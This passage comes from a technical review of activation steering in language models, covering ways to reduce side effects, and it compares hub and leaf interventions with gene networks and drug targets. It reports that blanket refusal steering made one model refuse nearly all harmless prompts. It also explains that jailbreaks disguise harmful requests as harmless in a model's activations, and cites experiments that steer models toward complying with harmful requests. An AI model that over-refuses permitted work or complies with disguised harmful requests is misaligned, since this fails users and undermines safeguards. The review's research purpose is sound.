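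The general score doesn't reflect this because MMLU questions rarely give a model any reason to refuse. A model could stop refusing entirely and still pick the same answers. Even the test on plain harmful requests was too easy, partly because Goyal and Daumé had chosen the strength and location of steering to keep compliance with such requests low. They hadn't considered jailbreaks when choosing these settings.

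The models' activations suggest why jailbreaks became more effective. Harmful requests with a jailbreak in front produce activations close to those of harmless requests, because the jailbreak is meant to disguise the harm. A direction that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests will therefore affect the disguised ones too.

### Making directions perpendicular

Partial orthogonalization starts with one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified refusals. It subtracts what they share from the first direction, as Park and colleagues did with their harm directions, and then ablates the remainder. The method preserved refusals of plain harmful requests fairly well, so it can protect a single related behavior that the developer has named.

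With more than two behaviors, the order of subtraction matters. If two directions are 60 degrees apart, subtracting one from the other turns the second by 30 degrees and leaves the first alone. A symmetric method turns each by 15 degrees instead. For any number of directions, it is

D′ = (DDᵀ)^(−1/2) D

where the rows of D are the original directions, scaled to length 1, and DDᵀ is the table of their cosine similarities. The rows of D′ are all perpendicular to one another and as close as possible to the originals.

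Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, applied both approaches to the Big Five personality traits in a Llama and a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters each. They steered each trait up and down, and another model rated the answers to personality questions from 1 to 5. Subtracting directions one after another reversed the effect of steering on two traits in Llama. Steering toward conscientiousness lowered the conscientiousness score by 3.0 points, and steering toward extraversion lowered the extraversion score by 3.1.

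The symmetric method avoided these reversals but hardly reduced the side effects. The table gives the difference in Llama's ratings between steering up and steering down.

| Trait steered | Change in that trait, before and after | Largest change in another trait, before | Largest change in another trait, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1, 2.9 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9, 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | +2.6 (agreeableness) |
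| Extraversion | 3.0, 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3, 3.7 | +2.8 (conscientiousness) | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1, 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Averaged over the five traits, the largest side effect shrank by about 7% in Llama and 15% in Mistral. The ratings appear to come from only eight to ten questions per trait, so even these reductions could be noise.

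Park and colleagues found that later layers can mix directions that start out perpendicular. Perpendicular directions are also a poor sign that behaviors are independent. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered seven behaviors in four models and measured how each affected the other six. The cosine similarity between two directions correlated at 0.29 with the effect. When Raj ignored signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.04, so steering along nearly perpendicular directions had side effects about as large as any others. Ong and colleagues likewise found similarity to be a weak predictor across 67 behaviors.

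Bhandari and colleagues think the model learned the traits together because they are correlated in its training text. The rating model may also have contributed, for instance by scoring a calm, friendly answer high on several traits. In either case, the traits might not be separate behaviors, and then no choice of direction would separate them.

Orthogonalizing may make the output less fluent. With the perpendicular directions, fluency was 4.4 out of 5 when steering toward openness and 2.8 when steering away from it, compared with 5.0 and 3.8 in the group's earlier work, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025). That paper also found that strict orthogonality made steering much less effective. The component that two traits share may help make either one sound natural.

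### Choosing the least damaging change

Orthogonalizing treats the protected directions as untouchable and everything else as free to change. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, instead give every direction a cost. Let h be the original activation, x the steered one, and f the direction for some other behavior. Steering changes the activation's alignment with that behavior by f · (x − h), and the collateral damage is the average squared change:

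damage = E[(f · (x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ = E[ffᵀ], where E averages over the directions f for other behaviors, measures how much damage each change does. The COAST method searches for the x that does the least damage while having the same length as h and reaching a chosen alignment with the target direction.

An invented example shows how this differs from orthogonalizing. It ignores the length requirement for simplicity. Suppose the activations have two dimensions, and steering must move them 1 unit along the target direction (1, 0). Two other behaviors have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1).

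| Change in the activations | Effect on first other behavior | Effect on second other behavior | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), ordinary steering | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| (1, −0.75), perpendicular to the first | 0 | −0.75 | 0.56 |
| (1, −0.29), least total damage | 0.37 | −0.29 | 0.22 |

Protecting the first behavior completely does more total damage than ordinary steering because it disturbs the second. COAST is designed to find the compromise in the last row.

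Nobody can list the directions for all other behaviors, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate the penalties from ordinary text. They replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over many activations, which most heavily penalizes disturbing the directions most active on ordinary text.

COAST was tested by steering four models toward complying with harmful requests and measuring their accuracy on six short benchmarks. For the same success at steering, it kept accuracy up to 20% higher than ordinary steering, which adds a direction to the activation. The fairest comparison is with Slerp, a simpler method that also keeps the activation's length fixed and turns it straight toward the target. Averaged over steering strengths, the two methods' accuracy differed by about 0.3 points or less, and neither was consistently better. Most of COAST's advantage over ordinary steering therefore seems to come from preserving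 the length, and very little from the costs it uses.

Nguyen and colleagues also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy in one model. This supports the formula less than its size suggests, because they compared the same methods at many strengths, and stronger steering would raise almost any measure of damage while lowering accuracy. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same decline in accuracy as strength increased, in both steering and fine-tuning.

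The penalties may also be wrong for safety. Ordinary text seldom calls for refusing a dangerous request, so the method could penalize changes to the directions involved in refusal only lightly, even though a developer values refusal highly. The developer can choose other weights, but this requires knowing which rare behaviors matter.

### Steering only when it is needed

Conditional steering leaves the direction alone and limits when it applies. The formula adds one factor to ordinary steering:

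h′ = h + α g(h) v

The gate g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current activation. At 0 the model runs unchanged, and at 1 it receives the full push. Some methods use only 0 or 1. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) uses a probe to scale the push according to how strongly the activations show the unwanted behavior. Activation capping is also conditional, since it changes an activation only when it passes a threshold.

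*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares steering every prompt toward refusal with steering only the prompts that a detector flags as harmful. In Zamba2, a model that combines two kinds of layer, steering every prompt raised refusals of harmless prompts from 11% to 63% at one location and to 99% at another. At the second location, the model was refusing nearly everything, which had made the steering seem like a strong defense against attacks. The detector flagged every harmful test prompt and none of the harmless ones. Steering only the flagged prompts cut the success rate of attacks from 31.7% to 5% at the first location and 0% at the second, while refusals of harmless prompts stayed at that test's starting level of 3%.

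A gate can also choose between opposite corrections. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, studied models that call software tools when they don't need to, or fail to call them when they do. Steering every prompt away from tool calls reduces unnecessary calls but also reduces needed ones. They trained a separate detector for each error and applied the matching correction only when that detector fired. Across six models, the rate of unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and accuracy on tasks that required a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%.

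*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate for each number in the activation. It fits two bell curves to each number's values, one for toxic text and one for ordinary text, and steers the number only if its current value is more probable under the toxic curve. It also skips numbers whose values hardly differ between the two kinds of text. In Gemma-3-4B, 6.5% of continuations were toxic without steering. When only small losses in fluency and knowledge were allowed, a gate on the whole activation reduced this to 3.5%, and adding the per-number gates reduced it to 0.5%. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the corresponding figures were 6.4%, 4.1% and 2.3%.

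These improvements are larger than those from the other two approaches, but they depend on the detector. Suppose a failure occurs on 1% of prompts, and the gate opens on 90% of those and on 5% of the rest. Compared with constant steering, this keeps 90% of the benefit and removes 95% of the side effects on prompts that didn't need steering. About 85% of steered prompts are still false alarms, because harmless prompts are far more common. Someone who wants to intervene on a hub might well accept this, since the intervention would disturb other behaviors on only about 6% of all prompts.

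Detectors are often less accurate than that in practice. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested a gate on medical questions, using a probe meant to detect likely errors. Constant steering corrected 39 of 300 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong. Gating removed this net loss but didn't produce a reliable gain. The probe was trained on the last token of each example and worked badly on tokens in the middle of an answer. There it signaled a probable error 93% of the time, so the gate was almost always open.

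Jailbreaks may be even harder to handle. If a disguised request produces activations that look harmless, as Goyal and Daumé found, a gate that reads the same activations could stay closed when correction is most needed. The perfect separation in Zamba2 shows this needn't happen with familiar prompts, but it doesn't show what would happen with attacks designed to fool the detector.

### Very specific behaviors

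A narrow intervention has to hit a narrow target as well as limit side effects. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested this with SteerEval, a benchmark that specifies each behavior at three levels of detail. For example, at the broadest level for autonomy, the model only has to express it. At the middle level, the model has to express it in a particular way, through self-directed choice. At the most specific level, it has to use the term "self-authored."

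The benchmark covers personality, sentiment and features of language, with eight concepts per area at each level. Another model gives each reply three scores from 0 to 4, for how well it shows the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. The table shows averages over the three areas for Gemma-2-9B.

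| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Difference between average activations | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Direction trained on preferred answers | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |

An ordinary steering direction worked as well as a prompt at the broadest level but had almost no effect on exact wording. Even the trained direction's score fell by over a third. Xu and colleagues found that steering more strongly often failed to produce the required wording, even when it damaged the rest of the reply. The other two models, from the Qwen and Llama families, showed the same pattern.

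Steering is therefore better suited to broad tendencies than to precise instructions, which gives developers who rely on it some reason to target hubs. But a specific behavior isn't necessarily a leaf. The benchmark doesn't measure effects on other behaviors, and its tasks involve adding unusual words, whereas a safety team usually wants to make a failure rarer. Its results are mainly a reason not to use an ordinary steering direction for something a prompt can state exactly.

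### What the developer leaves out

A developer can also protect abilities directly by rejecting any steering strength that harms them too much. Raj did this with three tests of knowledge, science and common sense. For each behavior and each direction of change, he chose the strength with the largest effect, provided that

min over k of L_k ≥ −ε

where L_k is a cautious estimate of the change in accuracy on test k, the lower end of its confidence interval, and ε is the permitted loss. With ε at 3 percentage points, both the intended effect and the protection held up on new questions in 40 of 55 cases.

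Abilities outside the three tests were not protected this way. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, and the models became 6.6% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. The math test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases, so the average is more reliable than any single result.

Adding math to the protected tests would be an obvious remedy, but every added requirement leaves fewer interventions to choose from. When Raj reduced the permitted loss to 1 point, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer. Some of these results probably reflect uncertainty in the estimates instead of real damage. Larger tests would reduce that uncertainty, but they wouldn't reveal damage to a behavior that nobody thought to test.

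The same limit applies to inputs. Goyal and Daumé consider tuning steering on jailbreaks as well as plain requests, but warn that this may not generalize to new attacks. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, use a gate that compares a prompt's activation with those of the examples used to build the steering method, and weakens or switches off the steering if the prompt is too unlike them. This is sensible when the unfamiliar prompt is a math question that needs no correction, but the gate also reduces or removes the correction when the unfamiliar prompt is a new form of the failure.

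The KL penalty in fine-tuning had a similar limitation, because it measured drift only on the training data. The loss from gating is greater for a hub than for a leaf, because a gate trained on known failures may prevent a hub intervention from correcting the unidentified failures that made the hub worth targeting.

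## Evidence from gene regulatory networks and drug targets

Biologists have much larger tables of cross-effects than AI researchers do. They have disabled thousands of genes one at a time and recorded how thousands of others responded. Drug developers also know which targets led to approved treatments and which led to trials that stopped early. Cells differ from language models in ways that limit the comparison, but this evidence shows what happened when people intervened on hubs and leaves in another complicated system.

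### How genes influence one another

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually holds the instructions for a protein. To make the protein, a cell first copies the gene into RNA, and the amount of this RNA is the gene's expression. Some genes, called regulators, code for proteins that raise or lower the expression of other genes. These influences form a gene regulatory network.

A master regulator influences many other genes, often through long chains. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, describe an experiment in which researchers altered the pathways that control eye development in fruit flies, and fairly complete eye-like structures grew on the wings. The flies already had the genes for building an eye, so a small change upstream was enough to set off the whole process. Intervening on a hub can therefore have large effects, but it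 also risks setting off a whole process in the wrong place.

To learn what a gene influences, researchers disable it, or "knock it out", and measure the expression of other genes. Each knockout fills one row of a cross-effect matrix. The number of genes whose expression changes measures the knockout's pleiotropy.

Regulators differ widely in how many genes they affect. In *Perturb-seq reveals TCF7 as a transcriptional link* (2026), knocking out the regulator EGR1 changed the expression of hundreds of genes, while more than half of the regulators tested had little or no effect when knocked out. Effects also varied widely when researchers added regulatory links to bacteria in *The propagation of perturbations in rewired bacterial gene networks* (2015), with the number of genes that changed expression ranging from none to thousands.

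### Why some networks have fewer hubs

*Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects* (Aguirre, Spence and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an earlier experiment on about 2 million human cells. Of the 5,247 perturbations that targeted genes whose own expression the experiment also measured, only 41% measurably changed the cells' overall pattern of expression.

They then looked at ordered pairs of genes, counting A's effect on B separately from B's effect on A. About 3.1% of the pairs showed an effect, an average of 165 affected genes per perturbation. Of the pairs with an effect, 2.4% also had one in the opposite direction. That is close to the 3.1% rate for all pairs, so knowing that A affects B gives little reason to expect that B affects A.

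To find out what kind of network behaves like this, Aguirre and colleagues simulated 1,920 networks of 2,000 genes each. They built each network by adding genes and links one at a time, favoring genes that already had many links, so that a few could become master regulators. They also sorted the genes into groups and made links within a group more likely. With k groups and a preference of w for links within a group,

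share of links within groups ≈ w / (w + k − 1)

With ten groups, 10% of the links fall within groups when the preference is 1, as expected by chance. That rises to 91% when the preference is 90, which makes the network highly modular.

The expression x_i of each gene then changes over time according to

rate of change of x_i = σ(α_i + Σ_j β_ji x_j) − ℓ_i x_i + noise

The first term is the production of new RNA. It depends on the gene's baseline α_i and on each regulator j's expression multiplied by its strength β_ji, where β_ji is negative if the regulator suppresses the gene. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps production between 0 and 1. The second term is the decay of existing RNA at rate ℓ_i.

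A gene's expression settles where production equals decay. Suppose a gene has a baseline of −1, a decay rate of 1 and a single regulator with a strength of 2 and an expression of 0.5. Production is σ(−1 + 1) = 0.5, so the gene settles at 0.5. Knocking out the regulator leaves σ(−1), and expression drops to 0.27. The same knockout has less effect when the gene has a second strong source of support. If another regulator had been adding 3 to the sum inside σ, expression would have dropped only from 0.95 to 0.88.

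In the simulations, a hub was a gene whose knockout changed the expression of at least 100 others by about 7% or more. The number of hubs depended most on the average number of regulators per gene, and was lower when genes had fewer regulators. Even among effects as small as 0.7%, 98.5% were indirect, passing through at least one other gene, so every extra link opens many new routes. Strongly modular networks also had fewer hubs, probably because most of a knockout's effects stayed within the gene's own group.

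Hubs were also rarer when a few master regulators held most of the outgoing links, because many other genes then regulated nothing and chains of regulation stopped early. If every gene instead regulates two others, chains starting from almost any gene can reach 126 genes in six steps. With the most uneven distribution of links, the networks had 89 hubs on average, but the median network had one.

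The simulated networks most like the real data had two or four regulators per gene, were highly modular and had a few strong regulators. Even these were statistically distinguishable from the real data, and the model leaves out much of what happens in a cell, including all changes to proteins after they are made. The simulations are good evidence that a network's structure can confine damage, but weaker evidence that structure is what confines it in living cells.

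### Changing a gene or something upstream of it

A biologist can change a gene's expression by two routes. A cis change is at the gene itself, for example in the nearby DNA that controls it, while a trans change is in another gene that affects it. Lowering false agreement directly is like a cis change, and lowering deference to reduce false agreement is like a trans change. The terms describe only the route, so a cis change to a master regulator still has wide effects.

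Vande Zande and Wittkopp (2022), in *Network Topology Can Explain Differences in Pleiotropy Between Cis- and Trans-regulatory Mutations*, compared cis and trans changes in baker's yeast. They used existing expression measurements for 6,123 genes in 1,484 strains, each with one gene deleted. For each gene, they treated deleting the gene itself as the cis change and any other deletion that altered its expression as a trans change. They counted a gene as affected if its expression changed by a factor of more than 1.7 and the change was statistically significant. The comparison was possible for 748 genes.

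One of them, *PTR2*, encodes a protein that moves small protein fragments across the cell membrane. Deleting it changed the expression of two other genes. Deleting any one of 96 other genes changed the expression of *PTR2*, and the median deletion among those 96 changed the expression of 104 further genes. Most genes followed this pattern, and deleting the gene itself affected more genes than the median upstream deletion did in only 30 of the 748 cases (about 4%).

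Deleting a gene directly also had the larger self-effect, because it eliminates the gene's expression, while deleting upstream genes tended to change that expression less. No refusal category in Sharma and colleagues' smaller models combined a large self-effect with small cross-effects in this way.

An upstream deletion might disturb more genes only because it adds its own effects to those of changing the gene of interest. Vande Zande and Wittkopp tested this by excluding every gene that the direct deletion also affected. Even then, the direct deletion disturbed more genes in only about 5% of cases. Most of the upstream deletions' side effects therefore did not come from changing the gene of interest.

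Wide effects matter mainly if they do harm, so the researchers also compared how well the strains grew in competition with one another. Among 4,985 pairs of a direct and an upstream deletion, the direct one reduced growth more in 21%. Direct deletion was usually safer, but its advantage was less consistent for growth than for the number of genes disturbed. That number explained only about 20% of the variation in growth. A count of side effects is therefore a rough guide to their total harm, and a developer likewise needs the weights w_j as well as the entries of the matrix.

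### The friendship paradox

The yeast result can arise without any special arrangement of links, through the friendship paradox. On average, people's friends have more friends than they do, because someone with many friends appears on many people's lists. Vande Zande and Wittkopp found the same pattern among genes. A gene that affects hundreds of others is upstream of all of them, so it turns up often when researchers look for what influences each gene.

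In an invented example with ten genes, gene A affects eight others, while B and C affect one each. The last two columns count the genes that each kind of deletion disturbs, excluding the gene of interest, as the yeast study did.

| Gene of interest | Genes it affects | Genes that affect it | Disturbed by deleting it | Disturbed by the median upstream deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B to I | none | 8 | – |
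| B | C | A | 1 | 7 |
| C | J | A and B | 1 | 3.5 |
| D to I (each) | none | A | 0 | 7 |
| J | none | C | 0 | 0 |

There are ten influences among ten genes, so a gene picked at random affects one other on average. But eight of the ten influences come from A, so an influence picked at random has an 80% chance of coming from the hub. In general, if genes affect m others on average, with a variance of s², then the source of a randomly chosen influence affects an average of

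m + s²/m

others. Here that is 1 + 5.6/1 = 6.6. If every gene affected exactly one other, the variance would be zero and the paradox would disappear.

Vande Zande and Wittkopp checked this explanation by shuffling the links in the yeast network in two ways. When each gene kept its number of outgoing links but the links led to different genes, upstream deletions still disturbed more genes than direct deletions in all 100 shuffles. When the links were scattered at random, which removed the hubs, the median difference between upstream and direct deletions was zero in 98 of 100 shuffles.

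A developer could run into the same problem by trying many steering directions and keeping whichever ones reduce sycophancy. A behavior that influences many others is more likely to influence sycophancy too, so this search would tend to find hubs even if the developer never meant to use one. A direction found this way needs a wider check for side effects than one built specifically for sycophancy.

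### Side effects of drugs

A drug usually works by binding to a protein, called its target. In *Target Essentiality and Centrality Characterize Drug Side Effects*, Wang, Thijssen and Yu (2013) combined data on 996 drugs, 4,199 side effects and 647 target proteins, and also used a map of which human proteins bind to one another. This network has hubs, as gene regulatory networks do, but its links represent binding between proteins rather than gene regulation.

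Each additional essential target was associated with about 19% more side effects from a drug. A target is essential if disabling its gene kills mice early in life or if human cells in a laboratory need the gene. The total number of targets was a poor guide to side effects, and among drugs with no essential targets, those with more targets had no more side effects. This is mildly encouraging for a developer who would rather combine several leaf interventions than use one hub.

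Drugs with a single, nonessential target tended to have more side effects when that target had more binding partners, although this trend was only just statistically significant. Side effects also increased with the number of bottleneck proteins a drug targeted. Bottlenecks lie on unusually many of the shortest paths between other proteins in the network. The researchers fitted these trends to median numbers of side effects, so individual drugs vary more than the trends suggest.

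These results seem to favor peripheral targets, but a drug also has to be effective. *Centrality of drug targets in protein networks* (Viacava Follis, 2021) compared 80 targets of approved, highly selective drugs with 1,743 other proteins that drug researchers had investigated. The targets of approved drugs were more central, in that they had shorter paths to the rest of the network and shared fewer of their neighbors with other proteins. Within most protein classes, however, they did not have more links than the other candidates.

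Viacava Follis suggests that good drug targets control parts of the network that no other protein controls as effectively. If several proteins reach the same neighbors, the body can compensate for the loss of one, much as the simulated gene with two regulators did. A drug aimed at a replaceable protein might have few side effects but also do little for the disease. Avoiding central targets could therefore reduce a drug's benefits along with its harms. Unlearning has a similar problem when a model can infer a deleted fact from the facts it retains.

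The evidence for central targets is weakened by the fact that researchers study successful targets more, and more study uncovers more links. The approved targets had 2.5 times as many publications on average as the others. Viacava Follis found only modest correlations between publications and centrality, and the main differences largely held up across several databases, but the analysis can't fully separate real centrality from the effect of extra study. The paper also recommends especially careful toxicity checks when a potential target is a highly connected hub.

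Some researchers propose targeting hubs deliberately. *Leveraging pleiotropy for the improved treatment of psychiatric disorders* (2024) argues that a drug for a hub shared by several disorders could treat more than one of them, and mentions five candidate genes linked to both Alzheimer's disease and major depression. This resembles the argument that one change to a model's deference could correct several failures. The drug approach is still a proposal, though, and a drug that targets a shared gene may not help with both conditions.

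### Targets with moderate reach

The largest study supports a position between the two. Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, combined 100,526 studies of how genetic differences between people relate to diseases and other traits. They counted the diseases associated with each gene, then compared these counts with the outcomes of drugs that act on the gene's protein.

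Drugs were more likely to be approved when genetic evidence linked their target to the disease they were meant to treat. If the target's gene was associated with at most five diseases, the odds of approval were 4.8 times those of drugs without such evidence. With ten or more diseases, they were 3.0 times as high, though the odds peaked at intermediate counts rather than falling steadily. The most successful category was genes with associations in two to five areas of medicine and a variant that alters the protein. Its odds of approval were 10.3 times as high, and it included 52 of the 242 approved uses with genetic support.

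Genes with many associations were also more common among the targets of trials that stopped over safety, even after the researchers accounted for genes with effects in opposite directions. This is surprising at first sight, because 92.5% of the variants associated with several diseases shifted the risk of all of them in the same direction, so a drug that imitated the protective version should help with several diseases at once. One exception is a well-known variant of the gene *APOE* that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and lowers the risk of a common eye disease.

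They point out that many traits, such as blood pressure, are harmful at both extremes. A drug can push all the diseases on a list in the right direction and still push something else too far. The same could easily happen with a model's caution. More caution might reduce every kind of harmful answer on a developer's list but also make the model refuse harmless requests.

Genes with many disease associations were more common among the genes that mice need to survive, but less common among those that cultured cells need. Tests on cultured cells would therefore have missed the danger of disrupting these genes. The harm depended on disrupting a whole organism, so passing a simple test was weak evidence of safety.

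However, drugs whose targets have more connections don't always have more side effects. Minikel and Nelson (2025), in *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs*, examined 567 drugs and found no correlation (−0.01) between the number of traits associated with a drug's target and the number of side effects on its label. But a side effect was 2.0 times as likely if genetic differences between people linked the target to a similar trait. For instance, seven targets had genetic links to a fast heartbeat, and 31 of the 40 drugs that act on them list it as a side effect.

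The two studies may disagree because Minikel and Nelson looked only at approved drugs, and the most harmful hub targets would have dropped out before approval. Drug labels also list many problems that the intended target doesn't cause, including some caused by the drug accidentally binding to other proteins. Either way, a developer learns more from knowing which behaviors an intervention affects than how many. A hub that mostly affects style may be a safer target than a leaf whose one strong link is to honesty.

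### How far the comparison holds

Genes are distinct physical units whose RNA copies researchers can count, whereas behaviors are labels that people have chosen and that another model usually scores. If a researcher replaces the label "thoroughness" with "gives examples," "explains steps" and "anticipates questions," anything that makes replies longer will be counted as having two more side effects, even though the model hasn't changed. Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviors but estimate that the effects in their matrices vary along only about five independent dimensions. Genes also respond in groups, but the number of genes doesn't depend on how researchers divide their labels.

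The steering experiments found effects between 33 to 50% of behavior pairs, compared with 3.1% of gene pairs in the human cells that Aguirre and colleagues analyzed. Some of this gap comes from differences in what counts as an effect, because estimates vary widely even between experiments on human cells. In *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function*, Moonen, Claringbould and colleagues (2026) reduced the expression of more than 7,000 genes in human immune cells. Of these perturbations, 81% changed the expression of at least one gene, but the average perturbation affected only 13, or about 0.17% of the possible pairs.

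Different cells, methods and statistical thresholds all contribute to such differences. *Fluctuation structure predicts genome-wide perturbation outcomes* (2025) finds that disturbing an essential gene tends to cause small changes in many others, many of which a strict threshold would miss. The steering experiments also pushed each behavior across the widest range that kept the text coherent. Still, the gap is at least tenfold, and thresholds are unlikely to explain all of it.

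In the human cells, the number of genes that a perturbation affected varied more than the number of perturbations that affected a given gene, so there were master regulators but no equally extreme targets. Steering showed the reverse, so the choice between a hub and a leaf may matter less for steering than for genes.

Evolution is a likely reason for the difference. A mutation that disturbs much of a cell usually harms the organism, so natural selection tends to remove it. Aguirre and colleagues suspect that this is why real gene networks have the features that limited hubs in their simulations. Ordinary training puts no similar pressure on a language model, because it rewards good predictions and answers regardless of what might happen if someone later steered the model. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, two unrelated behaviors became linked just because the training documents gave them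 to the same character.

Erden and Faltings argue that modular regulation lets organisms change one part alone or several parts together, and that current neural networks lack this kind of organization. Their claim about neural networks is probably too sweeping, since flattery and false agreement were fairly separable in some models. Still, language models may not have isolated leaf behaviors, even though the regulatory networks in cells have leaves.

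A knockout is also a cruder intervention than most developers would choose. It removes a gene, so its closest counterpart is full ablation, whereas steering can move a behavior slightly in either direction. Vande Zande and Wittkopp caution that natural mutations usually have smaller and more varied effects than deletions, and that some increase a gene's activity. Drugs are a better comparison in this respect because a doctor can adjust the dose. Drug results also reflect whether an intervention did more good than harm, which a count of disturbed genes doesn't measure.

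### What carries over to language models

The friendship paradox is arithmetic, so it applies to any system in which some sources affect more targets than others, but the size of the effect differs between systems. In Gemma-3-4B, steering one behavior had about 22 side effects on average. If the standard deviation were 7, the source of a randomly chosen side effect would have an average of 22 + 49/22, or about 24, which is only slightly more. In yeast, where deleting a gene changed anywhere from 0 to 1,013 others, the difference is large. The 4% figure is therefore not a reason to expect a similar advantage from acting directly on a model's behavior.

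The case for measuring interventions carries over more fully from genes to model behaviors. The expression of two genes often rises and falls together because a third gene regulates both, and changing one of the two may then not affect the other. In a realistic simulated network, Aguirre and colleagues found no overall correlation between how closely two genes' expression moved together and how much knocking out one affected the other. Knockouts were better than co-expression at finding direct links in every network they simulated. Developers who notice that two behaviors tend to appear in the same replies likewise learn little about how steering one will affect the other. Such observations may still help sort behaviors into groups, since Aguirre and colleagues think data from undisturbed cells can group genes fairly well.

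Tracing links on a diagram can't replace measurement either. Moonen and colleagues reduced the expression of 41 genes connected to immune diseases, which affected 815 others. Adding the genes affected by those 815 brought the total to 56% of all the genes tested. But any effect that had traveled two steps should have shown up in the original measurements, where only 815 genes changed. Most effects were presumably too weak to detect after two steps. A developer who knows that deference affects flattery, and that flattery affects warmth, should still measure how changing deference affects warmth.

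The simulations also suggest that developers could build more modular models, with better leaves, instead of searching for leaves in the models they have. Shilov and colleagues did something similar when they confined most of a model's biology knowledge to a part of its weights that they could delete. It is less clear that this would work for behaviors such as honesty or deference, which a model needs in almost every conversation and which may be useful because they aren't confined to one part of it.
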